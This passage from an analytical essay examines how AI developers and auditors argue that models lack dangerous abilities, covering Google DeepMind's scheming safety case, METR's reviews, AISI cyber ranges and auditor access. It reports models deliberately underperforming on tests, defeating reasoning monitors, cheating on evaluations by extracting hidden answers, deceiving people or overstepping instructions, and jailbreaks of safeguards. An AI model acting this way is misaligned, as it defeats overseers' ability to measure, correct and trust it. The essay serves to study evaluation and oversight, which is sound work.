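The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that Google DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They do not claim that severe harm will occur.

The first counter-case concerns how the tests are used, and part of it is that the argument is circular. Google DeepMind claimed that the model could not cause severe harm even if it had bad aims, so the company's argument has to hold for a model with bad aims. Such a model would have a reason to fail the tests deliberately, and the reviewers argue that it could do so with even modest strategic awareness. The low scores are therefore good evidence only if the model lacks this awareness, which the tests were partly meant to establish.

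The developer may be right that the model is well-behaved and would have tried its best, but the argument would then rely on the model's disposition. Google DeepMind chose an inability argument to avoid relying on disposition. The problem is also worse for tests of deception than for most tests of ability. A model that is good at chemistry may not know how to fail a chemistry test convincingly, but a model can use its skill at deceiving overseers to fail a test of that skill.

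Other evidence can help distinguish inability from deliberate failure. Fine-tuning on the test tasks would make deliberate failure harder to sustain, as in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game. A model's written reasoning may also help, since failing on purpose probably takes some thought. Google DeepMind found that 99.98% of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts appeared comprehensible and 99.85% appeared informative about the model's output. However, this evidence may not last. According to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google's newest model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, although its performance on hard tasks suffers. The model also recognises tests much more often.

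A developer can also check whether scores follow the trend of earlier models, as Redwood Research suggests. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest exercises in one set of cyber tests, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Yet it scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on many of the stealth and awareness tests. This could be chance, or the tests may depend on some quirk of the model's behaviour. But a trend check should flag a model that gets worse at these particular tasks while improving elsewhere, so the drop needs an explanation.

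### Oversight and the organisation behind the model

The second objection is that Google DeepMind relied too much on human oversight. Phuong and colleagues did not specify who would review the model's work, how quickly anyone could intervene or who could shut it down. An AI system can act faster than an employee and produce more work than people can check. Its copies share the same weights, so they may all make the same mistake at once. Reviewers get tired of alerts and tend to trust automated systems that have worked well before. If AI systems also help write the monitors and tests, the oversight is no longer independent of the models it is meant to check.

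The third counter-case is that testing a finished product can't justify deployment without evidence about the organisation that makes it. The reviewers describe four ways a safety case based only on such tests can fail. The developer may change the model after the tests. The testing software may contain errors, or the model may have tampered with it. Commercial pressure may weaken the oversight that the argument depends on. The staff may lack the training or safety culture to notice problems.

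This is similar to Feakins and colleagues' objection that other industries never rely on tests of a finished product alone. Their objection is hard to answer with better tests, because it is about relying only on tests. It would also count against most published AI safety cases, and the reviewers accept that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and not just Google DeepMind.

### How much weight the review can bear

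The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Many of the reviewers' criticisms concern missing documents, such as a list of hazards or a description of the deployed system, which may exist inside the company. Their criticisms of the tests are easier to check because Google DeepMind published the tests, so anyone can confirm that nine of the eleven awareness tests are alike.

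The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe. Safety engineers recommend this approach because it counteracts the bias of the people who wrote the safety case, but it makes the review one-sided. Some reviewers had never worked on a safety case. The review's judgements of "moderate" and "weak" come mostly from two team members, and other experts might have chosen different words.

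The reviewers judged Phuong and colleagues' paper by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, though they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the paper to make such a decision. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its capability levels for misalignment "exploratory and intended for illustration only". If the paper is only proposing a kind of argument, the standard was too strict, because a research paper of that sort doesn't need a list of hazards or a numerical risk target.

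But Google DeepMind soon used the argument in a real assessment. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied in November 2025 that the model was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because it was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The model had solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges. The company still described the approach as exploratory, but its reason for discounting the deception finding depended on whether those low scores carry over to real use.

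### Later versions of the argument

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review. Its revised policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out on 17 April, ten days before the date on the review, so it can't be a response to the published text.

The revised policy sets a single level for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when the company can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards. This requires enough stealth to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", which seems a lower bar than matching the most skilled humans. The Gemini 3 Pro report already used this wording. A lower bar partly answers the doubts about faster models and weaker oversight, because the company would have to act sooner.

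Once a model reaches the level, Google DeepMind will periodically assess the remaining risk. These assessments may consider the company's defences and the model's dispositions as well as its abilities. If a model reaches none of the levels in the policy, the company treats its risk as acceptable, reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The September 2025 version attached no such rule to the misalignment levels. The company's decisions now formally rely on inferring inability in use from failed tests, so the weaknesses of that inference matter more than when Phuong and colleagues first proposed it.

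Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) in its chemical and biological tests. One of the reviewers' main complaints about the earlier argument was that it acknowledged sandbagging and then treated the scores as reliable.

### What would make the inference stronger

In the numerical example above, the test was weak because a model with the ability would still fail 60% of the time. The most direct way to lower that figure is to test the system people will use. For the office agent, this means giving it the same tools, permissions and memory as in its real job, letting it work for several weeks in a realistic copy of the company, and having the usual employees supervise it.

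Testers could also separate lack of awareness from lack of skill. Suppose an agent fails to change a restrictive setting in 95% of attempts. The testers then repeat the task and tell the agent about the setting. If it now succeeds 90% of the time, lack of skill can't explain the original failures. The agent either didn't notice the setting or noticed it and did nothing. If it still fails, the test was measuring skill with tools and provides little evidence about awareness.

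To find out whether the tests would catch a dangerous model, developers need a model known to have the ability, as Kaur recommends for tests of other harms. They could also give several models both the short tests and a full-scale exercise, and see whether the models that fail one also fail the other. Hsu and Arnesen made a similar comparison for conduct, between test results and real use. If a model failed the short tests but did well in the full exercise, the developer would learn before release that the short-test results did not transfer.

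Real use provides another check on test results. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* examines one case, from an official tutorial, in which the model appeared to treat an explicit rule as optional, and looks for signs of both stealth and situational awareness. One disputed case proves little, but if a model clearly succeeded in use at something it had failed in tests, that would show the tests had missed an ability. A lack of reported cases would be much weaker evidence of inability, since successful stealth goes unreported.

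Even a well-supported result will expire. Google DeepMind's argument depends on the absence of certain abilities, and the company is working to improve some of them because an agent that understands its surroundings and plans well is more useful. The reviewers therefore recommend that a developer state in advance what would end a safety case, such as a new model version, a wider deployment or a jump in measured ability. Phuong and colleagues' four-month period was not tied to any such condition, and a new memory system could make the test results out of date within a week.

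## How developers decide when their tests no longer show a limit

Google DeepMind could point to tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed. When a model passes, its developer needs other evidence for any limit it still wants to claim. This was a common problem by 2026, because many tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show a limit any more.

Item response theory offers a way to calculate how much a test loses as scores rise. If a model gets an item right with probability P, the information that the item provides about the model's ability is

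a²P(1 − P),

where a is again the steepness of the curve. This is greatest when P is 50%. At 99% it is about 25 times smaller, so a tester learns roughly as much from 100 items of that kind as from four that the model gets right half the time. The same loss occurs at 1%, which means a test can also be too hard to separate a weak model from a moderately capable one.

### Who has to prove what

A developer may not know which side of a capability threshold its model is on. In the office agent example, the company will require a second signature on every payment once the agent can complete 50% of a set of fraud exercises. After testing, the company estimates that the agent can complete between 35% and 60% of them.

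If the company acts only once it has shown danger, one signature is enough until the bottom of that range reaches 50%. If it acts as soon as it can't rule danger out, it needs the second signature today, because the top of the range has already reached 50%.

The choice also affects how much effort a developer puts into testing. With very poor tests, the company's range might run from 10% to 90%. Under the first rule it would still add no safeguard, so it gains from testing badly. Under the second it would have to add the safeguard, and could show that the safeguard is unnecessary only by improving its tests. The drawback of the second rule is that some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need.

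Anthropic applied the second rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards that includes filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft of its weights. Anthropic said it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for these safeguards. It was still comfortable ruling that out for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, which stayed at ASL-2.

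One of Anthropic's trials illustrates the difference. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25%. Those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% (±13 points), and those with Sonnet 4 scored 42% (±11 points). Anthropic's threshold was 2.8 times the internet-only score, or 70%. Both groups scored below that, but if we read the margins as ranges of plausible scores and ignore the uncertainty in the 25%, Opus 4's range extends to 76% and Sonnet 4's only to 53%. The trial did not prove that Opus 4 was dangerous, since all the participants also made critical mistakes.

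OpenAI made similar decisions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could browse the web and use other tools, as High capability in biology, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex. From such a rating, a regulator can conclude that the developer has not ruled out the ability, but not that the model has it.

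On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, it determined that Astra had reached the threshold.

### A test that lasted one use

Outside evidence about that determination came three months later, on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, the institute's hardest cyber range. A cyber range is a simulated network that models try to break into. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. Zero Energy had much stronger defences, and AISI had planted no route through them.

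GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers thought the findings supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

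Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI had switched off some Windows protections for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

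These caveats limit what the successes prove about real networks, but they don't set an upper limit on the models' abilities. With 12 successes in 12 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Zero Energy was too hard for one model and too easy for the next one tested, so AISI never got an intermediate score from it. This is a problem for any developer that bases its safety margin on how much the previous model improved, because Sol's zero successes gave no sign of how close its successors were.

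### Opus 4.6 and the survey of 16 employees

A developer that can't show a limit on a model's ability to help with cyberattacks can add safeguards and carry on. That is harder when the feared harm could come from the developer's own use of the model. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report considers one such case, models that automate research and development. The company worries that very rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries, or that models with dangerous aims could do great harm if they ran the research. The report rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low because the model was far from able to automate all the work, which is an inability argument.

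Anthropic used its own AI research as the example because it understands that field best. It compared Opus 4.6 with an entry-level researcher or engineer, a much lower standard than a whole research organisation. A model that can't replace one junior employee presumably can't replace the whole organisation either.

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems | Solved about 21 of 45 on average |
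| First internal set of AI research tasks | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Second internal set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the 0.6 at which Anthropic could no longer rule out entry-level ability |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold, by Anthropic's count |
| Trend across models | Progress probably steady, with low confidence |

Two of the three test sets therefore no longer supported the claim. Other results also weakened it. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports that, in one experiment, the model achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task with a 100-fold threshold. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. The company acknowledged that the limit was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests, and the survey became its main evidence.

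Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether the model, with three months of improvements to its tools and scaffolding, was more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher. This question has an advantage over a test score because it allows for better elicitation in the near future. The employees had also seen the model do actual work, though not always in its final version. They said it couldn't manage a week-long, loosely defined task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

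thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release the model under ASL-3, but thought the process behind it was breaking down and might not reach the right answer for Opus 5.

### What METR's split verdict means

METR reviewed the automated-research argument in May 2026. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on that evidence alone.

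METR mostly criticised the survey, objecting to its small sample, its framing and its coarse answers. It had also found in earlier research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Because the answers were so coarse, an employee who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have had to answer no. So sixteen people could all answer no even if each thought the danger was quite likely.

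Anthropic counted a missing response as a no, so there were fewer than 16 actual answers. By the calculation used for failed attempts, 15 noes from a random sample would be consistent with up to 18% of the staff saying yes. But the survey did not use a random sample, and employees' votes are at best indirect evidence of what a model can do.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't fully automate research, but the danger may increase well before that point, because a model might already speed research up substantially.

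METR accepted the conclusion anyway because it had other evidence, including results from its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. So Anthropic was probably right about the model, but the argument in its report was not enough to show that.

METR based its verdict partly on evidence that appeared after the release, which Anthropic could not have used when it decided to release the model. The verdict therefore supports what Anthropic decided but not how it decided, and the same procedure might give the wrong answer for the next model.

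Some of METR's evidence also came from observed behaviour. This is better evidence here than it would be for sabotage, because a model that automated a whole field of research would be hard to overlook, but the evidence arrives late. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress and run larger surveys with more detailed answers.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026) also had trouble measuring the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same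 software.

The result depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | |

No way of scoring tasks on which a model cheated is clearly right. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Its honest score could be anywhere in that range, because without cheating it might have solved none of the five tasks or all of them. Leaving those tasks out gives 60%, but that assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the others, when it may have cheated on exactly the tasks where it was stuck.

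METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. The longest time in the table, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR had estimated a horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A reader could at least compare the top of that range, just under six hours, with the length of tasks in a real research project.

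METR nevertheless judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, neither of which suggested that Sol was far ahead of other leading models. This is a reasonable way to estimate a model's ability, but it assumes that progress is fairly smooth, which was not the case on Zero Energy.

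### Arguing from what a model still does badly

A developer can point to particular weaknesses instead of relying on total scores. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) does this for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, which concern producing known weapons, but not CB-2 capabilities, which concern novel ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says these weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce human expertise.

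The argument from one weak step can work even when most of the other tests are saturated. Outsiders can also watch for improvement in the weaknesses it relies on, since that would undermine the argument.

It still depends on nobody else being able to supply what the model lacks. In February, Anthropic described the threat from novel weapons as coming from moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert support. Teams with that support might not need the model to replace an expert. Anthropic has since revised its threshold for novel weapons, so its current description of the threat may differ.

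The comparison with Mythos 5.1 also means that any mistake about that model carries over to Opus 5.5. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 had the same problem. Anthropic has used comparisons for several models. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 argued that the model did not advance the frontier of capability, and in July Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 argued that it was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Even if each comparison is sound, small differences can add up to a large one. If five successive models were each 5% better than the one before, a difference testers could easily call modest, the fifth would be 28% better than the model that preceded all five.

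Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which should give some protection if the CB-2 judgement is wrong.

Anthropic's argument about automated research has changed since February. It says Opus 5.5 is still far from substituting for its researchers, and also that its internal measures show no sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. The second claim addresses the possibility METR raised, that research might speed up before it is fully automated. Measures of the pace of development also can't saturate, because they have no maximum score.

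A doubling of the pace is a higher bar than it may sound. In February the median employee surveyed reported a 100% gain in productivity, but a company whose staff work twice as fast on half their tasks, and no faster on the rest, finishes its projects only a third faster. The measure's weakness is that Anthropic would detect a sustained doubling only after it had begun.

### Do the companies explain their conclusions?

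Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, argued in 2025 that developers published test results without explaining why those results implied safety. OpenAI's o3 did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, yet OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the High threshold and didn't say what result would have changed its mind. He also objected to weak elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

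Later that year he noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. Their claims of safety therefore rested on safeguards, mainly filters that block harmful answers and security against theft of the model weights. He thought some of these safeguards were adequate and others opaque or dubious.

His first criticism applies less well to Anthropic's February 2026 report, which gives the thresholds, the results and the survey question. METR could find the flaws in the argument partly because Anthropic had set it out. But the report also raises a new version of the problem. Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.6 would mean a test could no longer rule out entry-level ability. Opus 4.6 scored 0.613, and Anthropic did not change its conclusion.

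A model that scores above the threshold hasn't been shown to have the ability, and Anthropic can reasonably look at other evidence. But that evidence has to be strong enough to show that the model lacks the ability, which the test could not do. METR judged that the survey was not strong enough.

The Opus 5.5 card also makes a claim of the older kind, that Anthropic saw "no indication" that the model could develop novel offensive cyber capabilities. The strength of this evidence depends on whether Anthropic's tests could have revealed that ability. None of AISI's earlier ranges had brought out the original security research that the two Astra models did on Zero Energy. AISI plans to test other companies' models, which would make it easier to judge how much weight to give "no indication".

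Stein-Perlman's second observation holds up well for misuse. By rating Opus 5.5 CB-1 and Astra Critical, the developers concede that each model has a dangerous ability, and they rely on safeguards to contain it. The observation doesn't hold for automated research, where Anthropic's February report says plainly that the case for low risk depends on the model's limited capabilities.

A developer that relies on safeguards to argue that a model is safe still has to show that there is no serious jailbreak, meaning a way around those safeguards. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5.5. This is also a search that found nothing, so its value as evidence depends on how many people searched, how skilled they were and how long they had.

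### What would let a test show a limit again

The simplest remedy is a harder test. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI intends to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's network and run the test from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Separate results would be more useful than one overall score because they could show which step a model can't yet do. If a model always succeeded from inside but never got in from outside, a company would know to concentrate on its outer defences, though the limit would not cover an attacker who starts with a stolen password.

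Testers can also choose measures that keep changing after the success rate reaches 100%. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time they finished, but the median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures show that the newer model is better, which the success rates don't show. They also show how cheap such an attack has become, though they don't set an upper limit on ability.

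Harder tasks would not solve METR's difficulty with Sol if models cheated on them as well. Testers would instead have to close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks, so that each attempt succeeds or fails without cheating. METR suspects that its prompts and the wording of its instructions also influence how often models cheat, so clearer rules might recover some of the lost data.

A developer should also say beforehand what it will do if a model exceeds the threshold. For Opus 4.6, the developer could have committed to treating the model as capable of entry-level research if it scored above 0.6, unless another named test with its own threshold showed otherwise. A survey designed after the main tests have saturated is a poor substitute, because its designers already know which answer would allow the release.

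None of this will work for long if models improve faster than testers can build new tests. AISI took five months to make Zero Energy, which was useful as an upper limit only for a model that OpenAI had already replaced. To get a limit that lasts until the next release, testers would have to make a test well beyond the best current model's abilities, with enough intermediate steps to show how close the next model comes to the limit.

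## What an outside auditor needs in order to check a claimed limit

When tests no longer show a limit on what a model can do, developers rely on staff surveys, comparisons with earlier models and searches that found no jailbreak. Most of this evidence comes from the company that wants to release the model, so an outside auditor has to be able to check it.

Suppose the company with the office agent hires an auditor. She might check whether the company complied with its own policy of requiring a second signature once the agent can complete 50% of the fraud exercises. She might check the agent's conduct in its 200 tasks. Or she might check the limit, which is the company's claim that the agent can't get a forged payment past the bank.

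A company can pass a compliance check and still be wrong about the limit. It may have run every test in its policy and recorded every result honestly, but used tests too weak to show what the agent can do. An auditor also needs different access to check compliance than to check the limit.

| What the auditor checks | Access she needs | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Records: the policy, test logs, minutes of decisions, interviews with staff | Whether the tests in the policy were good enough |
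| Conduct | The deployed system, or a random sample of its logs | Whether the system would behave well in other situations |
| The limit on ability | A helpful-only version that she can fine-tune, full transcripts of the developer's tests, and a budget for her own elicitation | Whether someone with a better method could get more out of it |

An auditor can find weaknesses in an argument from documents alone, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but not the evidence for it. However, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming argument often couldn't tell whether a document didn't exist or just hadn't been published.

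### Why asking questions is not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for giving auditors more than black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the weights and internal state, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to background information such as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results. As far as was publicly known in early 2024, outside auditors of the leading models had been given only black-box access and little background information.

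Barnett and Thiergart argue that querying a model can reveal a fault but can't prove that there is none. An auditor with only black-box access also can't separate the model from its filter, so when an office agent declines to forge an invoice, she doesn't know whether the refusal came from the model or the filter.

Casper and colleagues also hope that looking inside a model could provide evidence that something is absent. For example, a model might pander to its users' politics. If a classifier couldn't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones based on the model's internal state, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any collection of sample conversations. Mahran's point about probes applies here, since one classifier's failure doesn't show that every classifier would fail.

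*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when auditors need stronger access. Black-box tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks. The paper also says their results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This is a good argument for black-box audits of conduct, where the auditor wants to know what the customers' version does, although a model that recognises the audit may behave differently. The argument is much weaker for checking a limit on ability, because the customers' version has refusals and filters that can hide what the model is able to do.

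An auditor may need less intrusive access to check a limit than this debate suggests. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes queries to a helpful-only model with its filters off as black-box access, since the auditor still sees only what the model writes. If she can also read the model's raw reasoning, she can better distinguish refusal from inability. The paper classes fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, which a developer can offer while keeping the weights on its own servers. Fine-tuning is worth the extra trouble because, in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training on a single correct demonstration removed hidden underperformance that had survived training to remove refusals.

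### Transcripts and time

An auditor also needs to know why a model failed the developer's tests. Charnock and colleagues note that full transcripts could show whether a poor score reflects a real limit or inadequate testing. Auditors have sometimes had to accept much less. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

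A handful of transcripts may not be enough. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign it to give regulators at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Suppose a broken tool caused 10% of the failures in a test. The chance that five random transcripts of failures include none of those is

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%.

An auditor would need 29 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The EU's AI Office, which oversees the code, can ask for more samples, but it has to know that it needs them.

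An auditor with excellent access can still run out of time. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. Suppose the auditor wants to run 895 attempts at the bank's check, the number needed if the bank locks the account after three tries. If each attempt takes two hours and she can run ten at once, they will take 179 hours, or about seven and a half days without a break. She would need more than the week even if she spent no time on elicitation.

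Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That would leave our auditor about 20 calendar days to improve her prompts, tools and training before the counted attempts begin. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the developer may change the model substantially during those weeks, in which case she would be testing a different model from the one it releases.

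### Security and confidentiality

Developers have reason to be careful, because someone might steal the weights or trade secrets through an auditor's account. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and that evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass technical knowledge between them.

Casper and colleagues reply with three kinds of protection:

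- **Technical:** the auditor runs her tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. She could also develop the tests on a mock model and have them run on the real one.
- **Physical:** she works in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear sites.
- **Legal:** she signs a confidentiality agreement and follows rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

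They also observe that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from each other.

These replies address the concern about stolen weights better than the concern about dangerous knowledge. An auditor who finds a way around a model's safeguards will still know it after she leaves the secure room. Casper and colleagues also concede that nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure enough for a rigorous audit. Charnock and colleagues think existing safeguards can probably manage the risks, but acknowledge that running these safeguards takes staff time that a developer may not have.

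The auditor also has secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both sides need privacy and explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to provide it. If a developer can see the auditor's fraud exercises, it could train the agent to refuse them without changing its other abilities. The EU code therefore forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without the evaluators' express permission.

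### GPT-5.5 and the untested configuration

In 2026, AISI tested the cyberattack skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the safeguards meant to keep the public from using them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its external red-teaming campaigns confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not verify the fix because it was unable to test the final configuration properly.

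Transformer concludes that the public has only OpenAI's word that the safeguards work. They may well have worked, but AISI's result was for the earlier configuration. A fix that blocks one jailbreak may leave others open, especially when the first took only six hours to find.

Some results carry over from one configuration to another. Suppose an auditor tests the office agent with its refusals trained away, its filter off and every tool it will have at work, and shows that it can't get a forged payment through. The limit she finds also covers the agent with the filter on or a tool removed, provided these changes only take options away.

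If an agent commits a fraud with its filter on, it can also do so with the filter off. An auditor who can test only one configuration for ability should therefore choose the least restricted one. To check a claim about safeguards, however, she needs to test the version that customers will get, because the least restricted configuration changes the safeguards themselves.

The EU code partly allows for this by defining a "model" as a collection of versions. For assessing risk, the collection includes the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

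### METR's audit of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. The assessment covered the companies over a set period rather than one model at its release, so it could include unreleased models.

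METR asked whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to ability, disposition and reach. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it found:

- **Means:** where progress was cheap to check, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an adversary.
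- **Motive:** when tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity:** the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could fail.

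METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This limit depends on how hard the company looks. METR says its access let it state this without the caveats that earlier projects needed. Some of its evidence, such as the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible, could not have come from querying a model.

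The limit was also temporary. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR was more independent than in its earlier work, because the companies had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for risk assessments, though companies have supplied access and tokens (the computing use its tests require). But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, so a company with alarming results could have kept them out of the report. The companies could also remove non-public details. Readers depend on METR's judgement of what mattered, because it flagged a removal only if it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were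 neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

### Evaluators inside the company

Part of METR's evidence came from a researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. The researcher played a misbehaving AI model to test the software that monitors Anthropic's agents, and defeated the monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned in private, and METR believes the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had covered the researcher's notes as they cover a model's written reasoning. METR infers that current models would find the monitors very hard to defeat. A black-box auditor could not have run this test, because it tested the company's oversight.

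In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In November, OpenAI agreed to have Apollo Research assess its safety claims.

An embedded evaluator can keep up with configuration changes, which an outsider with a week's access can't, but she depends on the company for her desk, her accounts and her next visit. METR says its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of its pilot and smaller decisions along the way, and this pressure is likely to be stronger for someone who works in the building. Commitments to embed evaluators will therefore be worth more if they let the evaluators publish without approval and require the company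 to say publicly when it ends the arrangement.

### What the rules require

| Rule | Evidence of ability | Evidence of conduct | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
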